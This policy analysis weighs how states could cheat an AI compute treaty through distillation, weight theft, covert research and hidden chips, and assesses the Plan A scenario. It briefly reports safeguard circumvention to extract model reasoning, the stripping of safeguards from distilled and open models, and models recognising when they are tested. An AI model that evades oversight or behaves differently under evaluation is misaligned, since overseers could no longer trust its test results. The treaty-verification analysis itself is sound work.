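A cheating state with few chips can copy what a stronger model has learned, or look for a training method that needs less computing. Both are hard to detect with satellites, power meters or chip registries. AI developers commonly use distillation, the main way of copying, and in 2026 American companies published detailed claims that it had been used against them. There is less evidence about secret research into training methods, since no treaty yet gives anyone a reason to hide it.

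### What the weaker model learns

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, on the answers. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists four ways to use the teacher. The developer can collect new training examples from it, or its step-by-step reasoning, which many American companies hide to prevent this. The developer can also use the teacher to filter errors out of existing data, or to grade the student's attempts at hard problems during reinforcement learning.

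The student model must already have learned language and general knowledge from a large body of text. Distillation doesn't save the cost of that earlier training, but a cheater can avoid it by starting from a model that someone else has released.

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how much computing distillation saves, but the computing needed to train on the teacher's answers is easy to estimate. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that the example solutions used to fine-tune DeepSeek-R1 came to 6.4 billion tokens. At six FLOP per weight per token, training a model with 70 billion weights on that many tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, or five days on 16 H100s (own calculation). The reference agreement does not restrict runs of this size or require 16 H100s to be registered.

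Distillation helps less as the student approaches the teacher's ability, because a student that only imitates gets no solutions to problems the teacher can't solve. Checking a solution is sometimes easier than finding one, so a student might overtake its teacher in some areas by practicing on problems the teacher can grade but not solve. This takes many attempts per problem, and the student's developer has to supply the computing.

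### The disclosures of 2026

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed accusations. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese developers and gave much larger numbers.

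| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million (May–July) |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May–July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |

(A dash means that Anthropic named no figure, or none that is comparable.)

The Alibaba campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. In June, Anthropic had told American senators about nearly 29 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026). Either the traffic grew quickly after that or Anthropic later found accounts it had missed.

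Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly also forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, passed off the replies as their own models' work and kept some of them for training. The other developers named in September were Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime is accused of using Claude transcripts bought from data vendors, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

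Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. None of the named companies seems to have published a denial. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reported that the Chinese government has rejected the American claims and threatened countermeasures if Washington uses them to contain Chinese AI. It also cites a report that an American developer, Thinking Machines, generated some of its early training data with other companies' models, including one of Moonshot's.

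The claim that large-scale distillation took place is fairly well supported, though the exact counts come from Anthropic alone. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter export controls, and outsiders can't check its records. It says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract reasoning, and that most such activity on its platform appeared to come from China. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, though it did not limit the problem to China. In September the National Security Agency and other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of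 Model Distillation* (2026).

### How much the students gained

The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the students improved. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom CNAS cites, estimates that the 16 million exchanges reported in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. That is 23 to 63 times the size of the DeepSeek-R1 fine-tuning set. Training a 70-billion-weight model on all of these tokens would take 6 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP (own calculation). Under the reference agreement, that run would need approval and might violate the separate ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP.

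Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it doesn't say how much. CNAS mentions limited measurements by Epoch AI in which distillation meaningfully improved publicly available models on specific benchmarks. No independent study seems to have measured how much any of the accused companies gained.

A proper test of distillation's effect would require training the same model twice, with and without the teacher model's answers. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the companies' base models nor their data, and that a full-scale test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this pattern, but so could companies choosing to invest in useful skills.

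CNAS also argues that well-run firms in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't keep paying for something that didn't work. It adds that a researcher at Fudan University has urged Chinese companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts". This is decent evidence that the companies expected a benefit, but weak evidence of its size, which could be anything from a few months of progress to a modest saving on data.

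### What copying is worth under a treaty

Under the reference agreement, people could keep using existing models, many of which took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train. A state that distilled one of them would get a weaker version of a model it was already allowed to use. Payoff here means only what a state gains by cheating beyond what it would have by complying, so the payoff in raw capability is close to zero.

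The state would still gain control, because the distilled model runs on its own chips, where no provider can read or refuse the requests. Anthropic says its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model, and that such a model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges used to train it contain little on those subjects. The state could also use the model for forbidden AI research without supervision.

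The payoff is much larger if the agreement lets one side stay ahead. For example, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for an American lead of 12 to 24 months and treats distillation as one of the two main ways Chinese developers keep up. If the computing used in frontier training grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, a one-year lead is equivalent to a 15-fold advantage in computing. A state that closed half the gap by copying would gain the equivalent of about a fourfold increase in computing (own calculation). Such an agreement would therefore have to protect the leader's models as carefully as its chips.

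The simplest protection against distillation is to withhold the strongest model from the public. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which only selected customers can use. But a treaty that keeps useful models widely available can't rely on restricting access, so providers would have to watch for suspicious customers.

A provider can look at what a customer asks, who the customer claims to be, where the traffic comes from and its pattern over time. Resellers can disguise everything except the prompts, which must still reach the model. Each provider also sees only its own part of the traffic. Amazon, which offers Claude through its cloud, promises customers that it won't share their inputs and outputs with the model developers. CNAS proposes that companies exchange hashes of suspicious signals without revealing the prompts, and a treaty could make this exchange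 compulsory.

Providers can detect even small campaigns. Anthropic traced the 150,000 DeepSeek exchanges reported in February to individual researchers. But a provider knows only about the campaigns it caught, so the share that escaped is unknown. By Lambert's conversion, 6.4 billion tokens would require between 260,000 and 680,000 exchanges, which Alibaba's alleged operation could have collected in two to six hours at its peak (own calculation). A buyer of other people's transcripts never contacts the provider.

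An agreement could also regulate the student model's training data. Scher suggests that it might limit how much AI-generated text the data contains, or which models may produce that text, and that inspectors could run detectors on the data. Methods for proving which data a model was trained on still need work. Such limits would also help against a cheater that already has a forbidden model and distills it into a small one whose training looks legal.

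### Stolen and open weights

A state that steals a model's weights gets the model without training it. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can transfer in about three hours (own calculation). Scher thinks corporate security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. Any traces would be in the victim's computer systems, so the verifier would depend on the victim to notice and report the theft.

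A state could also obtain trade secrets through AI companies' employees. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes a former Google engineer, convicted in January 2026, who stole more than 1,000 files about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. Like distillation, theft is most valuable where an agreement preserves a lead.

Anyone can download open-weight models. Using them breaks no rule of the reference agreement and gives a cheater nothing that others don't have. They matter because nobody can recall them, so a verifier should assume that every model released before signature will remain available to every cheater. Anthropic notes that users can remove any safeguards from these models. The models also provide the ready-made base that distillation needs.

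### How small a secret laboratory could be

None of this takes a cheater far past the best existing model. To get further, a cheater with few chips needs better algorithms, which is why the reference agreement restricts research. The main evidence on how much equipment such research takes, reported by Scher, comes from Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). Barnett examined the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that researchers had developed about half of these innovations with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP in total.

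Eight H100s perform 10^21 FLOP in less than four days (own calculation). The reference agreement allows anyone to keep up to 16 H100s unregistered and requires approval for training runs only from 10^22 FLOP. A laboratory working at this scale would therefore break the agreement only through the purpose of its experiments.

Other evidence suggests that small laboratories would struggle. Scher cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that several of the most consequential innovations differ in value between small and large scales. A researcher with eight chips could overlook or misjudge such an idea. Engineers at AI companies also report that many ideas do well in small experiments but disappoint in large ones.

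The two findings are compatible. Barnett's figure of one half counts innovations without weighting them by importance, so the few that matter most could be in the other half. He also looked at ideas that two successful developers had adopted, so his figure leaves out the failures and the large runs that showed which ideas were worth adopting. A secret laboratory with eight chips could probably come up with good ideas but would have trouble identifying them. Testing them would take more chips, which would expose the laboratory to the usual means of detection.

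### How quickly the limit would have to fall

The more research survives the ban, the faster better algorithms would erode the compute threshold. Scher guesses that 1% to 10% of the earlier effort would survive. The effect on progress is uncertain because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. A tenth of the effort would give a tenth of the progress if progress were proportional to effort, but nearly a third if it followed the square root of effort. The table starts from a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today and applies both assumptions to the estimate that algorithms now improve threefold a year.

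| Assumption | Improvement per year | FLOP needed after ten years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research continues as now | 3-fold | 1.7 × 10^19 | 44 minutes |
| Rahman's assumption for software under the agreement | 1.5-fold | 1.7 × 10^22 | 1 month |
| 10% of effort, square root | 1.4-fold | 3 × 10^22 | 8 weeks |
| 10% of effort, proportional (or 1%, square root) | 1.1-fold | 3 × 10^23 | 20 months |
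| 1% of effort, proportional | 1.01-fold | 9 × 10^23 | 4 years |

(Own calculations. Ten years of the present trend is a long extrapolation.)

Without restrictions on research, the limits on chips would eventually be useless. If research is restricted, the outcome ranges from almost no change to a legal cluster of 16 chips being able to produce the forbidden capability in a month or two. Rahman's assumption is near the bad end of that range. Because the verifier wouldn't see the progress that cheaters make in secret, it would have to lower the threshold on a schedule rather than wait for published results, and accept that some of the cuts would burden honest users needlessly.

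### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on research, sorted into four groups. Five of the 28, such as educating researchers, do more to prevent violations than to detect them.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, stings | The verifier may not know whom to watch |
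| Declared high-risk organizations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans | Work done elsewhere |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods, monitoring of what models are asked to do | Chips the verifier hasn't found |
| Spread of models and know-how | 3 | Protecting weights, algorithms and data | Gives delay, not continuing assurance |

(The last column is partly Scher's assessment and partly inferred from his descriptions.)

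He considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best means of finding covert projects. Research leaves fewer physical signs than a training run, but it needs people with rare skills, and a verifier can draw up a list of them. Intelligence services could watch for known researchers who change jobs or rent chips. Sting operations could also deter researchers, because anyone who received a secret job offer couldn't be sure it was real. Researchers also tend to write down their ideas and results, so a search under warrant may find written evidence.

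For declared organizations, Scher favors automated checks. An AI system would read all the code, experiment logs and research documents at a company such as OpenAI and report only whether they contained forbidden work. This would protect trade secrets better than human readers could. Inspectors would have to be sure that all code went through the review and that nobody could trick or subvert the system. Human auditors could work alongside it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

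The most useful check on declared chips may be a review of training methods. A secret laboratory that finds a better algorithm needs a large cluster to benefit from it, and nearly all large clusters would be monitored. Inspectors would compare the code of each training run with the methods known before the agreement and ask where anything new came from. A cheater could then use its discovery only on hidden chips. Without this review, the cheater could use a secret method in an approved run just below 10^24 FLOP and get a model well beyond what the limit was meant to allow.

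Testing finished models is a weaker substitute. Unexplained progress would suggest that someone had broken the rules on computing or research, but researchers can't reliably predict how good a model should be, and some models now recognize when they are being tested. Scher therefore treats a surprising score only as a reason to investigate.

Several of the mechanisms could do harm. Software that watches every researcher's computer could also help a government silence critics, and a careless definition of forbidden research would stop harmless work. Scher acknowledges both dangers and is unsure how easy verification would be. Nobody has tested the mechanisms together against a team hiding research. They look fairly strong against a known company, whose staff and computers can be inspected, but weak against a state project with loyal staff and chips that the verifier doesn't know about.

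### When AI systems do the research

Most of the mechanisms for detecting covert projects depend on research needing human experts. If AI systems can do the research, a cheater needs far fewer people who might talk. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. AI systems are also easy to copy and harder to find than people, especially if they are small enough to run on ordinary computers.

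The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, reviewed the evidence on automating AI research in 2026. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a similar time. Using a simple forecast, the research organization METR predicts that AI systems will automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But as of August 2026, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in overall AI progress, and IFP considers it possible that even full automation would only sustain the present pace. Much of the evidence also comes from companies measuring their own products.

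Running such a system takes little hardware. If 16 H100s reached 10% of their peak speed when generating text with a 70-billion-weight model, which takes about two FLOP per weight for each token, they would produce about 11,000 tokens a second. That is enough to run some 200 copies continuously at 50 tokens a second each (own calculation). However, a model of that size may not be able to do useful research, and its experiments would compete for the same chips. If experiments are the main bottleneck, the copies would spend most of their time waiting for results, but researchers disagree about how severe that bottleneck is.

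Automation makes some checks easier. A government can record everything an AI system does at a declared site without raising the objections that recording people would. Classifiers could screen requests and outputs for forbidden research, as AI companies already do for other misuse. The September disclosures suggest that providers can see this kind of work, since Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training environments and study model designs.

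Screening works only on chips the verifier controls, and a model can run on so few chips that screening would have to cover almost all of them. Scher's alternative is to prevent models that are good at AI research from being built or spreading. For example, an agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a new model's training data and require the model to score low on tests of AI research. Another option is to let chips run only approved models. The nearest precedent is copy protection for music and films, which has a poor record.

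### Cost, detectability and payoff

Tokens for distillation cost an assumed $5 to $15 per million, so 6.4 billion cost less than $100,000 and 400 billion cost $2 million to $6 million. Resellers charge much less. The research rows below assume $300,000 to $1 million per person per year, 10,000 frontier researchers worldwide before the ban, and progress proportional to the square root of effort. They also assume that the cheater uses its discoveries in an approved run at the legal limit. Payoff is measured in tenfold increases in computing, and the penalty again cancels one such increase.

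| Route | Cost | Chance of detection | Payoff | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, everyone under the same cap | Up to $6 million | 50% (20–80%) in a year | About 0 | −0.5 |
| Distillation, against a one-year lead | Up to $6 million | 50% (20–80%) in a year | 0.6 (0.1–1.2) | −0.2 |
| 100 researchers for five years | $150–500 million | 75% (40–90%) | 0.24 | −0.7 |
| 10 researchers for five years | $15–50 million | 15% (5–40%) | 0.08 | −0.1 |
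| 10 people with AI systems equal to 10% of the former world effort | $15–50 million | 20% (5–50%) | 0.75 (0.1–1.5) | 0.4 |

(Own estimates. The chances for research start from a 0.3% risk per insider per year.)

The assumed penalty is probably too high for distillation, since the known consequence for the accused companies so far has been losing their accounts. At a tenth of that penalty, copying against a one-year lead would have an expected gain of about 0.25.

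On average, secret human research gains a state little, because a large team is likely to leak over five years and a small one makes little progress. But a small team could make a breakthrough. If ten people found something as valuable as the transformer, which has an estimated factor of 7.2, their payoff would be 0.86 and the expected gain about 0.6, the same as for a hidden building with 1,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody can say how likely that is, but a state might fund several small teams in the hope that one succeeds.

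Automated research is the only route in the table with a clearly positive score, but also the most speculative, since no one knows whether AI systems on so few chips could match a tenth of the world's former research effort. An effective review of training methods would lower the score by keeping the state from exploiting approved runs. Much also depends on when an agreement is signed. If developers release models that can do AI research before then, those models will stay in circulation and the verifier will have to look for very small groups of chips.

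## A covert national program that combines the routes

A government could combine several routes in one covert program. It could divert chips before an agreement starts, run them at hidden sites, copy published algorithms and steal a model's weights to build on. The most developed public estimate of what such a program could achieve comes from AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario that a small team of forecasters released in July 2026.

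In the scenario, the United States and China agree around 2029 to put nearly all AI chips into data centers that each side can audit. The reference agreement halts progress, but this deal lets it continue under a shared ceiling on AI ability. The two governments raise the ceiling until the mid-2030s, hold it at the level of top human experts while researchers work on safety, and go on to superintelligence in about 2040. Companies have to publish their research but keep their model weights secret. One branch of the scenario follows a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam.

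### How many chips a state could hide

The estimate starts with the chips that China could divert in the year before the deal. The scenario's supplement on covert projects puts this at 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval), according to a reader who quotes it in the comments under a follow-up post by the AI Futures Project. The figure assumes that China diverts chips competently and the United States enforces the plan competently. It counts only what China could take without giving the Americans "unambiguous evidence of violation", so they might well be suspicious.

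The same reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The project replied that this figure is "before accounting for detection", which presumably means the verifier could still find the chips once the deal is in force.

The covert project in the scenario is smaller. In a reply to another reader, the AI Futures Project put it at about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. About half of the worldwide total is used for AI research and development, so a covert project that used all its chips for this would have about 0.5% of the world's research computing.

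The table compares these amounts with China's own stock. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026), Tom Davidson puts China's share of the world's computing power before the deal at 8%, which would be 16 million H100-equivalents.

| Case | H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Share of China's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 200,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Covert project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% | 3% |
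| Median | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 9% |
| High end of the interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 18% |

(Own calculations, from a world total of 200 million.)

The world total may be larger by the time the deal starts. If it reaches 400 million, the median would be about 0.4%, which is closer to the middle of the interval on a logarithmic scale. Astral Codex Ten assumes that 1.5% of chips stay hidden, slightly more than the top of the interval, so its account is close to a worst case.

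A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would be very hard to hide in one place. It would draw 500 megawatts at one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, or about 220 megawatts with the more efficient chips that Epoch AI expects by 2028. Even a hidden 100-megawatt data center has an estimated 85% chance of being discovered within two years. The cheater would need either exceptional concealment or many smaller sites, each with its own staff.

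### Why the authors expect slow progress

The paper predicts that AI systems will take over more and more AI research until each generation speeds up the next, a process often called an intelligence explosion. It estimates that this process would be six times slower with a tenth of the computing power (80% interval 3.5 to 8).

A covert project would be short of computing power by more than a factor of ten. In a comment under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, someone speaking for the scenario's modelers says it would have about 30 times less than the leading companies had before the deal. This is consistent with the project having one in 400 of the world's chips, because the comparison is with a single company. Thirty times the project's 500,000 chips is 15 million, or 7.5% of the world total.

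If the sixfold slowdown applies to every factor of ten, a project with R times less computing than the leader slows down by:

Slowdown = 6^(log10 R)

If R = 30, a covert project would need 14 years to do what a leading company could have done in one.

| Computing power compared with the leader | Slowdown of 3.5 per factor of ten | Slowdown of 6 | Slowdown of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times less | 3.5 years | 6 years | 8 years |
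| 30 times less | 6 years | 14 years | 22 years |
| 100 times less | 12 years | 36 years | 64 years |

(Time needed for one year of the leader's work. Own extrapolation; the project's full model is more complicated.)

Without a deal, the scenario has superintelligence arriving in 2031, about a year after the pause would have begun. One reader calculated that the covert project would get there only in about 2044, and asked why one year of work should take more than ten. The authors answered that progress depends heavily on computing power, and the covert project has very little of it.

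In their comment, the modelers estimate a chance of around 10% that a covert project will build AI at the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and a chance of about 50% that the deal will have collapsed or been badly weakened by then.

Both figures depend on when the deal starts. According to a reply under *Additional research for Plan A*, covert projects are much more worrying if the deal comes deep into the intelligence explosion. The deal in the scenario starts about a year before AI can fully automate coding, which the reply describes as early enough. If a leading company had only three months of work left, a covert project 14 times slower would need three and a half years to do it.

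### Leaked algorithms and worn-out chips

The 14-year figure assumes that the covert project gets no outside help. Under Plan A it would get some, because anyone can read the research that companies have to publish. Plan A therefore aims for legal progress to come mostly from more chips, which don't spread to covert projects the way algorithms do. Regulators would ban dangerous methods, and the plan also aims to encourage algorithms that work only at a large scale, which a small project couldn't use.

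They also expect companies to spend less on research that competitors can copy. But a commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion says one team member has since agreed, on a podcast, that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation.

Even modest leaks would shorten the project. If published algorithms made each hidden chip 10% more productive every year, the project would take just under 10 years instead of 14. It would take about five years if the gain were 50% a year, and about three if productivity tripled every year, as it has recently (own calculations, which treat a better algorithm as equivalent to more chips).

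Stolen weights could save more time, because the project could start from the best legal model. The modelers think a covert project would struggle to use legal AI systems for its research, since providers would monitor requests. Providers couldn't monitor a stolen copy running on hidden chips. In the scenario, the two governments quickly become confident that they can prevent theft, and let companies resume scaling in January 2030. The authors say the date isn't essential, but the plan needs both governments to agree eventually that the weights are safe. They also list distillation among the problems that need more work.

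If 5% of the hidden chips wore out each year and the state couldn't replace them, the project would take about 21 years instead of 14 (own calculation). A critic in the same discussion believes that most chips break after about five years of use. If so, the project would run out of hardware after doing about a third of the work.

### Measurements and judgments

Hardly any of these inputs come from measurement.

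| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| World computing power today | About 20 million H100-equivalents | Estimated from sales and company reports |
| World computing power at the start of 2029 | About 200 million | Forecast |
| Share that China could divert | 0.1–1.4% | Judgment |
| Slowdown with a tenth of the computing power | 6 times (3.5–8) | Model with an uncertain rate of software progress |
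| Chips that fail each year | 5% | Rough estimate |
| Undetected success before 2040 | 10% | Model built largely on judgments |

The AI Futures Project says that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The 80% interval therefore describes their uncertainty. They had no record of past covert AI projects to base the interval on.

Epoch AI's median estimate of past smuggling is about 3% of today's world total, more than twice the 1.4% at the top of the interval. Smugglers worked under easier conditions than a treaty cheater would, but the comparison still suggests that 1.4% may be too low an upper limit for a government that prepares before signing.

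### When a second route is worth the risk

Adding a route to a covert program raises the payoff, but it also brings in more people and purchases that could give the program away. On the scale used for the earlier routes, let V be the payoff of the existing program, L the penalty, v the extra payoff from the new route and d the chance that the new route exposes everything. Adding it is worthwhile only if:

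v / (V + L) > d / (1 − d)

A hidden building with 1,000 H100-equivalents has a payoff of 1.1 tenfold increases in a year, and the assumed penalty is 1. Doubling the number of chips adds only 0.3 because payoff is measured in tenfold increases, so the second batch is worth adding only if it has less than about a 12% chance of exposing the program. An algorithm that makes every chip 5.6 times as productive adds 0.75, which justifies a risk of exposure of up to 26%.

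| Program | Payoff | Chance of detection | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden building alone | 1.1 | 25% | 0.58 |
| Building and 1,000 chips rented from an uncooperative host | 1.4 | 33% | 0.62 |
| Building and 1,000 misreported chips at a declared site | 1.4 | 48% | 0.26 |
| All three sources of chips | 1.6 | 53% | 0.22 |
| Building and secret research by ten people with AI systems | 1.85 | 40% | 0.71 |
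| Rented chips and the same secret research | 1.85 | 28% | 1.05 |

(Own calculations from the central estimates for each route, with the weakest checks at the declared site. They assume that the chips can work together and that each route runs an independent risk.)

Renting from an uncooperative host scored 0.89 on its own, so a cheater with that option would do worse by also hiding a building. The best combinations pair one source of chips with better algorithms. A state could also do the research first, spending five years looking for a better method with very few chips and preparing a large site only if it found one. This would keep the most visible part of the program short. The last row is less attractive than it looks, because the state would be running its most valuable secret on someone else's computers.

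The routes' risks of detection are unlikely to be fully independent. If routes share staff, fewer people could talk, but one informant can expose every route. Using separate teams limits what each person knows but requires more people in total. Even if one team stayed hidden after another was discovered, the other signatories would probably punish the state for the part they had found and search harder for the rest.

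A large program becomes harder to hide the longer it runs. Suppose the project with 500,000 H100-equivalents needs 1,500 insiders for ten years. If each has only a 0.01% chance per year of exposing it, a thirtieth of the central rate assumed for hidden sites, the verifier still has a 78% chance of learning about it (own calculation). Similarly, the discussion tentatively concludes that the verifier would very likely detect a project of that size, and one critic puts the chance that espionage would uncover a project with 100,000 chips at over 70%.

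### Leaving the agreement openly

A state could instead expel the inspectors and use its declared chips, which would give it far more computing power than a covert program. Epoch's estimates imply that China has roughly 2 million H100-equivalents today. Together these could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 20 minutes and 10^27 in about two weeks (own calculation). Everyone would know about the violation at once, so the outcome would depend on whether other states could stop the project within days.

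A state that leaves openly is certain to be penalized, so its expected gain is (1 − q) × V − L, where V is the payoff, L is the penalty and q is the chance that others stop the run in time. A month of computing on 2 million H100-equivalents has a payoff of 3.3 tenfold increases. With the usual penalty of 1, leaving openly has a higher expected gain than a hidden building unless q is above about 52%. If the penalty is three times as large, as it might be if the response were military, leaving is barely worthwhile even if others have no chance of stopping the run.

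Astral Codex Ten notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. These cases fit poorly with one Plan A commenter's argument that states prefer quiet violations they can deny and almost never defect openly. The modelers also seem to think deals often break down, since they put the chance of collapse or serious decline at 50%, five times their figure for a successful covert project.

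Secret cheating can also prepare a state to leave the agreement. A state could develop better algorithms on a few hidden chips, then withdraw and run them on its declared chips. A critic of Plan A describes a version in which a secretly built AI helps its owner move a few percent of the legal clusters out of the other side's reach and connect them to an economy already full of robots.

### Davidson's dry tinder

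Plan A would make an open withdrawal much more powerful over time. Davidson calculates that the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 in the scenario, and another hundredfold by 2040. He assumes that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. An explosion that would once have taken a year would therefore take two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033 (25 times faster), and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

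The project's own sixfold estimate gives slightly worse figures, 10 days for 2033 and 7 hours for 2040. Its 80% interval runs from six days to a month for 2033, and from two hours to two and a half days for 2040 (own calculations). A state that withdrew could also immediately start using all the methods that companies had published and regulators had then banned.

In response, Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. China would build its data centers in Canada on the same terms. If one side broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy its rival's data centers.

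Davidson doubts that this would work. Detection might take days, by which time the intelligence explosion could be over, and the defector could copy its weights elsewhere before losing its data centers. His main worry is that the other side wouldn't carry out the threat. If the United States defected, China would have to choose between a race in which both countries kept their data centers and a strike after which both lost them. To keep the United States from quickly rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which would mean destroying most of the physical economy. After the strike, each country would have only the chips it keeps in storage, leaving China with a tenth of America's computing power instead of more than half.

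A nuclear threat deters because each side wants to avoid retaliation. Here the same fear would discourage the victim from punishing the violation. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems decide, without human approval, whether to strike, which would remove the hesitation but make a false alarm catastrophic.

His alternative is to freeze the supply of chips and let capability grow slowly through better algorithms. He isn't sure this is safer, but he would start there, because adding chips later is easier than persuading people to destroy them.

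The AI Futures Project accepts much of this and says that a version of Plan A that mainly limits computing power would address Davidson's concern and be easier to enforce. In the main discussion, one author calls a similar plan one of about five that can compete with the published plan. The remaining objection is that algorithms leak to covert projects.

In Plan A, legal computing power grows ten-thousandfold, so a hidden stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents soon becomes trivial, but the declared stock becomes increasingly dangerous if the deal fails. Under an agreement that freezes chips, withdrawal is less dangerous, but the hidden stock keeps its relative size. The same author says that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain one under a long halt, where it could improve its algorithms for a decade while everyone else made no progress.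 The reference agreement is a halt of this kind, so its verifier would have to care about much smaller projects than Plan A's verifier would.

### A breakthrough on few chips

All the estimates of slow progress assume that computing power remains the main constraint. Several critics object that someone may find a way to train AI with far less computing power. One points out that if a human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations per second, 1.5 million H100-equivalents have the raw speed of at least 1.5 million brains. Estimates for the brain vary enormously, but the comparison suggests that a hidden project might have enough hardware and lack the right algorithm. Astral Codex Ten concedes that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, an agreement between states that don't trust each other becomes impossible.

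The modelers reply that such jumps have been rare. People have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, and nothing in Plan A would make the discovery more likely. This is a fair reason for a low yearly probability, but the plan has to last more than a decade, and a 2% chance per year becomes an 18% chance over ten years. Past human failures are also a poor guide to a period when AI systems do much of the research, and much useful research has taken very few chips.

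### Whether fear would stop a government from cheating

One critic in the discussion is less worried about covert projects. The critic argues that the American and Chinese governments would sign such a deal only if they were afraid of AI, in which case neither would want to build it secretly. Another commenter replies that fear only leads governments to agree on a lower limit, and that each still has a reason to exceed it.

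For example, suppose that going slightly over the limit raises the cheater's payoff by 3 and lowers its rival's by 3, while the added danger lowers each side's payoff by 2. The cheater gains 1 and the rival loses 5. If both cheat, each loses 4, so both would be better off if neither did. If the danger instead lowered each side's payoff by 4, a lone cheater would lose 1 and have no reason to cheat. But governments this worried about the danger would presumably choose a lower limit, where going slightly over is less dangerous and they would again be tempted to cheat.

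As the first critic points out, countries sometimes keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them. But a verifier can't assume they will, and a government that underestimates the danger would be more tempted to cheat.

### Commitments that nobody can count

Plan A is most precise about chips. A commenter quotes a target of 99.99% confidence that the verifier has checked 99.9% of the computing power. The unchecked 0.1% would still be 200,000 H100-equivalents in 2029. The same commenter notes that the plan gives no comparable figures for how reliably AI systems refuse forbidden work, or for how much research a cheater could hide in innocent-looking messages.

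*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for describing how each side could destroy the other's computers without giving a procedure for deciding what counts as a violation. In the scenario, the two presidents settle one dispute over a new training method by bargaining, threatening and yelling at each other. The evidence of a dangerous AI project might be a disagreement among experts rather than something as clear as a missile launch detected by radar. The critique adds that a state could also use the destruction mechanism for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for example because its rival's economy depended more on AI chips.

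Privacy raises a similar problem. Plan A promises that providers won't keep records of some private conversations with AI systems, but the critique finds little that would make governments keep that promise. A government could keep every commitment about chips and still use the monitoring equipment to spy on its citizens.

The paper responds that transparency and the threat of destruction would be better than no agreement, even if governments have to settle disputes case by case, and it invites proposals for a better procedure. That comparison is reasonable, but it is a less convincing reason for a government to put its data centers within a rival's reach, because officials would want to know beforehand what could trigger an attack.

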